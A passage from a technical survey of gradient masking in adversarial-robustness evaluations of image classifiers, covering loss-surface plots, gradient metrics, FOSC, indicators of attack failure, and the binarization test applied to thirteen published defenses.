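| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 | 1.70 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

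At 8/255, the advantage of high realism shrank from 15.8 points to 4.9 as the attack grew stronger, and the last doubling of the steps still removed a full point of accuracy from the high-realism version. At 4/255, the advantage shrank from 19.9 points to 11.5 and was leveling off. Part of the remaining advantage comes from accuracy on clean images, which was 62.02% for the high-realism version and only 46.14% for the low-realism one. Realism clearly makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, but the evidence that it removes them is much weaker, and the similar loss surfaces add little to that evidence.

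In the study, when both attacks took 100 steps at 16/255, PGD with the true gradient left high-realism CRDR 2.54% accurate, compared with 7.98% for BPDA with the imitation network. PGD with only ten steps left it 13.93% accurate. BPDA's advantage over that shorter attack could look like a sign of masking, but it is explained by the difference in steps.

### What a two-dimensional slice leaves out

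For a CIFAR-10 image, the picture shows two dimensions out of 3,072. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) nevertheless treats its smooth plots as the result of "a brute-force search" of the region within the budget, and concludes that there is no masking. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) likewise takes smooth plots as verification. Both papers also report attacks on their defenses, and those results are much better evidence than the plots.

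The allowed region has one corner for each combination of moving every pixel value up or down by the full budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, that makes 2³⁰⁷² corners. A plot whose two directions consist of +1s and −1s reaches four of them. A random second direction is also nearly at right angles to any particular adversarial direction, for the same reason that random sampling is weak. If adversarial examples lie in a direction that neither axis follows, the plotted surface can be smooth and low even though the model is easy to fool.

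Lucas and colleagues turned the slice into a quantitative test. They searched subspaces of one to six dimensions around each image on a grid, with 1,001 points in one dimension and nine points per axis in six. Then they ran PGD inside the same subspace. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are the cause. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each method found for changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, counting an image as vulnerable if any method found an adversarial example for it.

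| Model | Grid | Random points | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| k-WTA | 95% | 88% | 63% | 91% |

PGD found every vulnerable image on the undefended model but missed 9% on k-WTA, even with 20 runs. In six dimensions it missed 17%. This test is fairer than looking at a plot because it compares two searches of the same region, but it cannot find an adversarial example outside the subspace.

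The scale of the axes can determine what a picture shows, as it did in the two views of k-WTA. Suppose an evaluator plots the loss around a 224 × 224 color image along two random directions, each with an ℓ2 norm of 1, out to a distance of 3/255. Moving 3/255 along either direction changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, less than a hundredth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Nearly any differentiable model would look smooth at that scale.

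The vertical axis can mislead as well. Plotting software usually stretches each surface to fill the frame, so a variation of 0.00005 in the loss can look rougher than a variation of 5. Evaluators can avoid this by plotting the defended model, an undefended one and an adversarially trained one on the same axes. They can also plot the surface around several images on which the attack failed, using more than one random second direction and two or more scales.

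No agreed threshold separates a smooth loss surface from a rough one. PGD still fools ordinary networks whose surfaces are irregular near some images, while a few small bumps may be enough to stop a short attack. A better check is to change the attack as the picture suggests, by adding a random first step, averaging gradients or replacing the loss, and see whether accuracy falls.

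## Can masked gradients be measured?

People can disagree about whether a loss surface looks rough, so several researchers have tried to use numerical measures instead of visual inspection. Some of these measures describe the gradient near an image, while others describe the attack, such as whether it was still making progress when it stopped.

### Five measurements of the gradient

Gomes computed five measurements on the 25 CIFAR-10 models that had been tested against FGSM, PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack, and averaged each over many images. Three of the measurements use the cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(a, b), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways.

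The simplest is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient at the original image:

‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

If a defense resists one-step attacks, its loss cannot keep rising steeply along the attack's path. A large gradient at the image therefore suggests that the loss curves sharply nearby.

The FGSM–PGD cosine similarity compares the change that FGSM makes to an image with the change that PGD makes in ten steps, each a quarter of the budget:

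cos(δ_FGSM, δ_PGD)

If PGD has pushed every pixel to the edge of the budget, this equals the share of pixels that both attacks move in the same direction minus the share they move in opposite directions. A value of 0.72 then means the attacks agree on 86% of pixels, and a value of 0.07 means they agree on 53.5%, compared with 50% by chance.

Linearization error tests how straight the model's output is. Let l be the logit of the class the model predicts, and let l̂ be the value that a straight line drawn from the original image predicts for a changed image x′:

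|l̂(x′) − l(x′)| / |l(x′)|

PGD collinearity is the average of cos(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁), where pᵢ is the move that PGD makes at step i. It falls when the attack keeps having to change direction. (Gomes's definition could also mean the total change after i steps, but consecutive totals overlap so much that they could hardly give the reported values of about 0.04.)

Robustness information uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the model's predicted class changes. The measure takes the direction in which the new class's score rises fastest relative to the old one's, both at that point and at the original image, and computes the cosine similarity of the two directions.

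The table gives the results for nine models at a budget of 8/255, where the budget matters.

| Model | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity | Linearization error | PGD collinearity | Robustness information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 0.25 | 0.29 | 5.4 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| PGD-trained | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
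| FGSM-trained, no collapse | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 0.40 | 0.07 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| FGSM-trained at 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 11.3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.10 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.02 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.02 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Gomes recommends two metrics, FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity. The similarity was at most 0.48 on the six models that Gomes classes as masked and at least 0.58 on the other 16 defended models. Collinearity also separated the two groups, with no defended model between 0.31 and 0.43. Linearization error separated them too at this budget, but its formula divides by a logit that can be close to zero, so a few images may dominate the average. On the collapsed model, the error rose from 3.4 at 8/255 to 148.5 at 16/255.

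The gradient norm did not reveal masking in Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, whose gradients were about as long as the PGD-trained model's. It also depends heavily on which images the evaluator picks. For the undefended network trained for 20 epochs, the norm was 0.25 on test images and 0.0001 on training images. The network classified all the sampled training images correctly, and a confident correct prediction produces almost no cross-entropy gradient.

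Robustness information did worst. The model trained at 16/255, which has no robustness to PGD, scored higher than half of the 16 unmasked defenses. Gomes suggests that the measurement depends too much on how well DeepFool works on each network. It may also be biased against robust models, because their nearest boundary is farther away, which gives the gradient more distance over which to change direction.

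Even the two recommended measurements need a baseline. The FGSM–PGD similarity is 0.07 for the collapsed model and 0.06 for the undefended network trained for 100 epochs, so a low value shows only that one step poorly predicts the result of ten.

Gomes therefore advises comparing each model with a robust one of the same architecture. This may not be enough, since the two undefended ResNet-18s have similarities of 0.29 and 0.06 despite sharing an architecture. The reference model should probably share the training recipe as well.

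A high value can also be misleading. In the earlier example where the loss rises gently to the right and steeply on the far left, FGSM and every step of PGD move right. Both recommended measurements equal 1, and both attacks miss the adversarial examples on the left.

### Checking the gradient against the loss

These measurements take it for granted that the software computes the right gradient. A finite-difference check tests this. The evaluator picks a direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, then computes the slope of the loss along v in two ways:

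slope from the gradient: v · ∇ₓL(x, y)
slope from the loss: [L(x + ηv, y) − L(x − ηv, y)] / (2η)

Finite differences estimate the slope using only forward passes, so no fault in the backward pass can affect the estimate. If the estimate disagrees with the slope from backpropagation, the gradient is wrong. This check could have exposed the needless BPDA wrapper in the first evaluation of SABRE.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) report such a check on their own defense, which puts four small learned filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and applies them at random. Training pushes the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so that an attacker who averages over them learns little. On a vision transformer, the median gradient length was 1.67. Along ten random directions per image, the median gap between the two slopes was 0.0056, 0.0077 and 0.0048 for η of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and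 10⁻⁴. They conclude that the gradients are informative and not masked.

The gaps are small, but the typical slope is no larger. A 224 × 224 color image, the usual input for this network, has 150,528 pixel values, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical slope along it is therefore only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the software had returned a gradient of all zeros, the gaps would have been about the same size, so the check could not have failed.

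The test would be informative if the evaluator divided each gap by the slope and also included the gradient's own direction, where the slope should be 1.67. A gap of 0.005 there would be an error of 0.3%.

The check also used BPDA, which replaced each filter's gradient with that of the identity function, although DRIFT's filters are differentiable. DRIFT's own attack results suggest that the replacement gradient is less useful to an attacker. Under PGD at 4/255, the vision transformer was 64.17% accurate when the attack used BPDA and EoT, and 56.74% accurate when it used EoT alone. A sensitive check should have picked up the difference between the two gradients.

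The check also depends on η. With η = 10⁻², a typical pixel moves by about 0.00003, while a PGD step of 1/255 moves it 150 times as far. On k-WTA, each gradient is valid only on a small plateau of the loss, so only a check over a distance comparable to an attack step would detect the fault. But a very small η magnifies rounding error. At η = 10⁻⁴, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the loss becomes an error of 0.0005 in the slope, more than a tenth of the slope that DRIFT's check was meant to measure.

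A correct gradient can still be masked. On the flat stretch of the toy model, both slopes are zero, so they agree exactly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes a real example, a fully differentiable front end that resisted gradient attacks by masking its gradients. It had a skip connection, which is a path that carries the image past the filter. DRIFT's filters have a similar design, with a skip connection around two convolutional layers. DRIFT's differentiability, which Guesmi and Shafique present as a protection against false robustness, is therefore weak evidence that its robustness is real.

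### Had the attack finished?

When an attack stops, the gradient at its final point indicates how much farther it could have gone. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned this into a measurement, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If PGD started from the image x⁰ and ended at xᵏ, then

FOSC = max over allowed x of (x − xᵏ) · ∇L(xᵏ) = ε‖∇L(xᵏ)‖₁ − (xᵏ − x⁰) · ∇L(xᵏ)

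The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the most that the loss could still rise, with each pixel allowed to change by at most ε, if its slope stayed the same as at the attack's final point. It is a sum over pixels. If the loss has slope g for a pixel that the attack has moved by d, that pixel adds ε|g| − dg. This term is zero when the pixel is already at the limit the gradient points to, and 2ε|g| when the pixel is at the opposite limit.

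Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The model had lower accuracy and higher loss on groups with lower FOSC, so a low value did indicate a stronger attack.

Li and colleagues used FOSC to study the TRADES runs that had looked robust to PGD but failed against Square. In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 of 200, while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed. The average cosine similarity between the signs of PGD's gradients at different steps, a measure closely related to Gomes's collinearity, changed in the same epoch. Around the same time, accuracy on the adversarial training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the clean ones, which also happens with label leaking.

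Masking depended on the batch size and the weight on TRADES's penalty (β), settings that researchers often treat as routine. With β at 3, Li and colleagues found masking in all ten runs with a batch size of 128, in seven of ten with 256 and in none with 512. With β at 1, they found it in all ten runs at every batch size, and with β at 6, in only one of 30 runs.

They then tried to repair the unstable runs. Whenever FOSC passed a threshold at the end of an epoch, they did not save that epoch's model, and they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The table shows average accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100. The repaired runs used the same random seeds as the unstable ones.

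| Runs | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42 | 24.40 | 20.09 |
| Unstable | 54.24 | 27.63 | 12.92 |
| Unstable seeds, repaired | 52.90 | 24.50 | 19.99 |

The repair closed the gap, which is good evidence that FOSC was detecting masking. It is less clear how much the noise contributed, since refusing to save masked models would have helped by itself. Researchers normally keep the model from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy, which favors masked models because masking raises PGD accuracy.

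FOSC cannot detect masking that makes the gradient zero, because both terms of its formula are then zero and the result is the same as for a perfectly converged attack. Wang and colleagues list a zero gradient as one of the two ways to reach optimal convergence. This is reasonable when the loss has a peak inside the perturbation budget, but badly wrong for a ballot classifier with saturated confidence. An evaluator who uses FOSC should therefore report the gradient norm with it. FOSC also shrinks in proportion to the gradient, so a threshold that suits one network may be far too lax for another.

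### Six indicators of a failed attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) listed six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with an automatic test and a remedy for each.

| Indicator | Fires on an image when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA for the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more under tiny random changes to the image | EoT, over the defense's randomness or over random points nearby |
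| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps contributed 1% or more of the attack's progress | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The changed image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no limit on the change fails | A different loss |

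Two of these need a formula. For unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the image and L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it:

V(x) = min(1, average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|)

The indicator fires if V is at least 10%. Across nine models, the average V was 0.41 for k-WTA, 1.00 for a defense that randomly transforms its input, and no more than 0.03 for the other seven, so any threshold from 10% to 30% would have separated those two from the rest. Because V is divided by L₀, a very confident model may trigger the indicator through a negligible change in loss, such as a rise from 0.0001 to 0.00012, which is 20%.

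For incomplete optimization, let L̂ᵢ be the best loss that the attack has reached by step i, out of n steps:

D(x) = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋₁₀| / (largest L̂ − smallest L̂)

The indicator fires if D is at least 1%. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole attack, so D equals 1 whenever the attack makes any progress. This is sensible, since ten steps are too few to tell whether the attack has leveled off. An attack stuck in a cycle has D = 0, so the indicator does not fire.

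Pintor and colleagues first described silent success as a general fault, and found it in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. SABRE's designers cited it when iterative attacks raised the defense's accuracy above the clean figure. In the original evaluation of k-WTA, silent success affected 23 of 100 images. Returning the best point instead of the last one would alone have lowered the reported robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

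The order of the tests saves computing time. The evaluator first checks ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either fault makes a full attack run pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators, fixes any problems found and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has detected a problem, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on ten images.

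### Seven evaluations, repaired

Pintor and colleagues tested whether the indicators would have caught real mistakes by replicating the evaluations of seven published defenses on 100 images each. Earlier work had already broken six of the defenses, so they knew those six evaluations were wrong. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under the original attack, the better of two versions of APGD (one with the cross-entropy loss and one with DLR), and the repaired attack.

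| Defense | Main indicators that fired | Original | APGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32 | 12 | 0 |
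| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 75 | 2 | 3 |

Some of the repairs were simple. For distillation, the team computed the loss from the logits instead of the saturated probabilities. For ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to differ from one another, they ran PGD for 100 steps instead of ten. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tries to detect adversarial inputs, and its original evaluation ran PGD without the sign operation. The gradients were so small that the attack hardly moved the image, so the team restored the sign operation and doubled the steps to 100.

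Two evaluations were harder to repair. The designers of the JPEG defense could not compute a gradient through the compression, so they had attacked the undefended classifier with DeepFool and tried the resulting images on the defended one. DeepFool, like C&W, makes changes that are often too small to transfer. The team that repaired this evaluation had combined the defense with a layer that distorts gradients. They used BPDA for both parts and a version of PGD that aimed for a confident wrong answer. Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs, and the original attack kept getting trapped in it. The repaired attack used a loss that steered away from that class. In both cases, the indicators could show that something was wrong, but a person had to design the new attack.

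On four of the seven defenses, unmodified APGD with the right loss already brought accuracy to 3% or less, so a stronger standard attack would have done as well as the indicators. The right loss varied by defense. On distillation, APGD left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR, while on Turning a Weakness into a Strength it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. The indicators added most on k-WTA, random transformations and JPEG compression, where the best APGD attack still left between 12% and 51% accuracy.

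On k-WTA, the tests also correctly flagged the repaired attack. After the team had averaged gradients over 2,000 nearby points, the incomplete optimization test still flagged 6% of images, and the unconstrained attack still failed on two of ten. The remaining 9% accuracy was almost certainly not real robustness, because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already brought k-WTA's accuracy close to zero by averaging over ten times as many points.

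There is less evidence about false alarms. None of the indicators fired for PGD on an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%, but these are only two models. The unconstrained-attack indicator also fired on all six of the other published defenses that the team tried. The tests needed little change to apply to other kinds of data. Three indicators fired on an attack against a neural network that detects Windows malware, and none fired on attacks against an Android malware detector or a model that recognizes spoken keywords.

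Pintor and colleagues compare a run in which nothing fires to a program that passes its tests, which may still have bugs.

### What the software checks by itself

AutoAttack includes a lighter version of these tests. It automatically checks for zero gradients and randomness, and Pintor and colleagues say their indicators inspired its maintainers. But AutoAttack only prints a warning, and the evaluator has to choose the remedy.

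Pintor and colleagues also point out a problem with how people use AutoAttack's output. When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example for an image, it returns the original. This doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants the accuracy. But if the evaluator attacks a substitute model and tests the returned images on the real defense, some of them will be unaltered, and the defense will get credit for classifying them correctly.

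Newer tools try to detect masking before running compute-intensive attacks, then adjust the evaluation to match. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source framework that computes three signals: the size of the gradients, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and how much the gradient changes when noise is added to the image. If at least two exceed their thresholds, the framework flags the model for masking, changes which attacks it prioritizes and runs a selected set instead of an exhaustive one. It also ranks models by how far apart the classes lie in the network's last layer of features. On the largest network tested, the gradient calculation and the ranking together took about 15 seconds, compared with 5,420 seconds for the full AutoAttack.

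The gradient signal goes by the name FOSC, but the formula is different from Wang and colleagues':

(1/N) · Σ ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

Gomes measured this gradient norm. It involves no attack, so it cannot indicate whether an attack has converged. Talluri treats values above 0.1 as a sign of masking. That threshold would flag four of the six masked models among Gomes's 25 and miss Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. It would also flag two of the three undefended networks.

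One model, a RobustBench entry called Wong2020Fast, seems to appear in both studies. Its designers trained it with a one-step method that takes little compute. Talluri reports 0.14 for it and flags it, while Gomes measured 0.011 and did not class it as masked. The two calculations may have used different images or scaled the pixels differently, and either difference would make it hard to apply a fixed threshold of 0.1 across evaluations.

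Talluri reports that the framework detects masking in 11 of 12 setups (92%) where it was already known to occur. Without the gradient signal, detection falls to 67%. But Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 because it gave at least 92% detection on those same 12 setups, so the 92% measures how well the threshold fits them. The detection rate also ignores false alarms, so a tool that flagged every model would score 100%. Talluri adds that the gradient signal is less informative for defenses with non-differentiable parts. These defenses are the most likely to return a gradient of exactly zero, which can never exceed the threshold.

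## Can an attack be tested on a weakness planted on purpose?

Comparing attacks or measuring gradients does not show whether the defended model has any adversarial examples to find. An evaluator can remove this uncertainty by altering the model so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then running the same attack again. If the attack fails on the altered model, it has missed an adversarial example that exists.

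Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed such a test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They named it the binarization test because the altered model chooses between only two classes. They compared it to a unit test in software, which runs a piece of code on a case with a known answer.

### Building the vulnerable model

Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor, f*, and a final linear layer that turns the features into one logit per class. The test replaces only the final layer, so anything in f* that masks gradients stays in place.

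For each test image x, the evaluator draws two sets of nearby points:

inner points: x itself and Nᵢ random points with ‖x′ − x‖∞ < 0.95ε
boundary points: N_b random points with ‖x′ − x‖∞ = ε

The evaluator then trains a new final layer, with weights w and bias b, to tell the two sets apart:

h(x′) = w · f*(x′) + b
h(x′) < 0 for every inner point
h(x′) > 0 for every boundary point

The new model h labels the original image x "inner" and each boundary point "boundary". Since the boundary points are within the budget, each one is an adversarial example for x.

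This guarantee holds only if the new layer separates the two sets without error, so the evaluator skips any image where training cannot achieve that. A linear layer can usually separate one boundary point from a thousand inner points, because it fails only when the boundary point's features are a weighted average of the inner points' features. Zimmermann and colleagues skipped only a few images, all on one randomized defense.

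The evaluator also rescales the weights so that h's logits cover the same range as the original model's. Otherwise the test could remove the flaw it is meant to expose. The ballot classifiers, for example, had logits so extreme that their gradients vanished. A new layer with small weights would have restored the gradients, so an attack could have passed the test and still failed on the original model.

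### One image, step by step

This example tests an attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using the settings that Zimmermann and colleagues used for most defenses.

1. Draw 999 random copies of the photograph in which each of the 3,072 pixel values has moved by less than 7.6/255.
2. Draw one more copy in which every value has moved by exactly 8/255, up or down at random. This corner of the allowed region is the planted adversarial example.
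3. Run the photograph and all 1,000 copies through f* and record their features.
4. Train w and b to separate the corner from the rest.
5. Change b so that the decision boundary lies very close to the planted example.
6. Run the defense's original attack on h, starting from the photograph, and record whether it finds a point within the budget that h labels "boundary".
7. Try 400 random points, 200 from inside the region and 200 from its corners, and record whether any of them succeeds.

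Suppose w · f* is 1.0 for the photograph, 2.0 for the highest-scoring inner point and 5.0 for the planted corner. Step 5 places the decision boundary 99.9% of the way from 2.0 to 5.0, at 4.997. The attack succeeds if it finds any point within the budget that scores above 4.997, whether or not it is the planted corner.

A simplified case shows why an evaluator can reasonably expect an attack to find the planted corner. Suppose f* returned the pixels unchanged, and training gave w the corner's pattern of +1s and −1s. The planted corner would raise the score by 3,072ε, while a random corner would typically change it by about 55ε. Random search would therefore practically never succeed, but a single FGSM step would land exactly on the planted corner. If something in f* masked the gradient, FGSM would lose this advantage, as it would on the original defense.

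Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the procedure on 512 test images. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. An attack passes if it scores at least 0.95, which allows up to 25 failures.

### How difficult the test should be

Four settings control the difficulty.

| Setting | Usual value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inner points | 999 | Harder |
| Number of boundary points | 1 | Easier |
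| Gap between inner and boundary points | 5% of ε | Easier |
| Position of the decision boundary, from the nearest inner point (0) to the planted one (1) | 0.999 | Harder |

Adding inner points leaves less room for adversarial examples, because h must label each of them "inner", while each added boundary point gives the attack another target.

If the test is too easy, any attack can pass it, so passing is not informative. If it is too hard, the planted example may be harder to find than the original model's adversarial examples, and even a strong attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest configuration and easing it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. An attack that doesn't reach that success rate in any configuration fails the test.

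An evaluator can adjust this test until the attack passes, so the score means little without the success rate of random search. A score of 0.98 is impressive if random search succeeds on 3% of images, but nearly meaningless if it succeeds on 90%. Zimmermann and colleagues consider a score that is not substantially above the random rate to be strong evidence of a poor attack.

Random search can succeed often even when adversarial points are rare. If all images were equally difficult, 400 random draws would succeed on 75% of them when only about one point in 290 was adversarial. Including corners of the region raised the random success rate significantly, so an evaluator who sampled only the interior would have overestimated the test's difficulty.

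### Defenses that reject inputs

Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attacker then has to find an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test for these defenses and leave the detector unchanged in both.

In the regular version, the evaluator resamples the boundary point until the detector accepts it, so that at least one adversarial example for h gets past the detector. Some attacks also need an ordinary input from another class, whose features they try to match. For these, the evaluator adds points that the detector accepts at a distance of 1.75ε, outside the budget, and trains h to label them "boundary" as well.

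The detector is tuned for the original classification problem and may reject hardly anything in the new one, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the planted example is a point that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects too. A sound attack on the defense must pass both versions.

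An attack that ignores the detector will struggle to score high on both versions. Suppose it always fools h, and the detector rejects 30% of the images it produces. The attack then scores 0.70 on the regular version and 0.30 on the inverted one. Whatever the rejection rate, the two scores add up to about 1 if the detector treats the attack's images similarly in both versions, so they cannot both reach 0.95.

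The original evaluation of ML-LOO, a detector published in 2020, scored 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted one, for a total of 0.89. Zimmermann and colleagues confirmed that the evaluation's attack targeted only the classifier. They wrote a version of PGD that also matched the features of an ordinary image to evade the detector. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

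### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defenses. For each, they tested the attack from the original paper and a stronger attack that had broken the defense by lowering its robust accuracy at least 12 points.

| Original attack | Stronger attack | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Passed | k-WTA, thermometer encoding, ECOC, saliency-guided training, class prototypes, a statistical detector, ML-LOO |
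| Failed | Failed | Adversarial Interpolation, Mixup Inference, hidden-space restriction, honeypots |
| Passed | Passed | EMPIR, Feature Scatter |

Two of the defenses needed an adapted test because they do not end in a single linear layer. For the ECOC ensemble, the team trained several new final layers. The class-prototype defense labels an image according to which of several fixed points is nearest, so the team assigned one of those points to the inner set and another to the boundary set.

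The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 defenses. Researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, so the test confirmed what they knew. The other two, ML-LOO and saliency-guided training, are better evidence that the test is useful, because nobody outside the original teams had shown that those evaluations were wrong.

*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) introduced saliency-guided training, which teaches a network to rely on the same pixels as an adversarially trained one. The table gives its reported accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

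| No attack | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.63 | 67.84 | 63.81 | 61.44 | 59.59 | 58.04 | 54.71 |

These results seem to show little sign of gradient masking. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, accuracy levels off as the number of steps grows, and random restarts changed the results by only about 0.02 points. FGSM accuracy is 13 points above AutoAttack accuracy, just outside the range that Gomes found on defenses without masking.

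The original attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, so it missed the planted weakness on about 96% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues examined the code and found a mistake in how it handled batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance. During training, the layer computes these statistics from the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values saved from training. The evaluation code had not frozen them, so the model's behavior changed while the attack was running.

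Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack's test score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell to at most 1%. They give the original robust accuracy as 60.15%, slightly above the 59.59% in the table.

The fault was in the evaluation code and may have weakened every attack in the table. If so, the attacks would still have ranked in the expected order, and comparing them could not have exposed the problem.

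### Two flawed evaluations that passed

The test missed the flaws in the evaluations of EMPIR and Feature Scatter. Zimmermann and colleagues call these misses false positives because the flawed evaluations passed.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among networks that store their weights and activations at different numerical precisions. Its original attack was sound, but the evaluation gave it the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. If the model misclassified a clean image, the attack pushed the image away from the wrong class and sometimes into the right one, which raised the measured robust accuracy. Even if the attack were otherwise perfect, this mistake could make robust accuracy appear as high as the model's error rate on clean images.

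The binarization test cannot detect this mistake because h labels every original image correctly, so its predictions on them always match the correct labels. The attack got a perfect score on the test despite the mistake. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting an image as fooled if the model misclassifies it without an attack.

The original paper reported 13.5% accuracy for EMPIR at a budget of 0.1. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a simple attack that averages the probabilities from EMPIR's three networks and runs 100 steps of PGD on the result. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031.

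The test was too easy on Feature Scatter. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues used 9,999 inner points instead of 999. They suspect that many more inner points might make the test hard enough. Another possible cause is that no inner point is a corner of the allowed region. The new layer may have learned to recognize any large change instead of the planted one, in which case almost any corner would fool it. Labeling some random corners "inner" might help more than adding points from the middle. An evaluator who saw the random success rate next to the score would call this result inconclusive, so reporting both numbers would have prevented the miss.

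Two misses in 13 is a rate of 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 45%. The 13 defenses were also not a random sample.

### Strong attacks that failed the test

According to the paper's abstract, the stronger attacks pass the test, but only nine of the 13 did. The other four scored higher than the original attacks but below 0.95.

An attack can refute a claim of robustness without being close to the best possible attack. If a paper claims 73% robust accuracy and an attack lowers it to 39%, the claim is wrong even if a better attack would lower it to 5%. If the attack fails the binarization test, that is a reason to think 39% is also too high. For Adversarial Interpolation and hidden-space restriction, the stronger attacks were standard ones from AutoAttack that nobody had adapted to either defense. The team that broke Mixup Inference had noted that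 their attack could be improved. Zimmermann and colleagues think a stronger attack may still be undiscovered for the honeypot defense, which plants weaknesses in a model to catch attackers.

The planted examples may also have been too hard to find, in which case some of these four results are false alarms. The study cannot settle this, because all 13 defenses turned out to be much weaker than claimed. Running a strong attack on a defense that has held up, such as standard adversarial training, would show how often the test wrongly rejects a sound evaluation.

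### How it compares with the other checks

The binarization test works on any attack, including transfer attacks and attacks that see only labels, whereas the indicators of Pintor and colleagues apply only to gradient-based attacks. But the indicators usually point to a cause and a remedy, and a low test score does not explain what went wrong. On k-WTA, both methods flagged the original evaluation. An evaluator could use the binarization test to check for a problem and the indicators to locate it.

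A test score is also harder to interpret favorably than a set of curves. ECOC's designers presented their curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew. But the curve still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where true accuracy cannot exceed 10%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* traced the problem to repeated logarithms that made the calculation unstable. Removing them and using a stronger attack reduced robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

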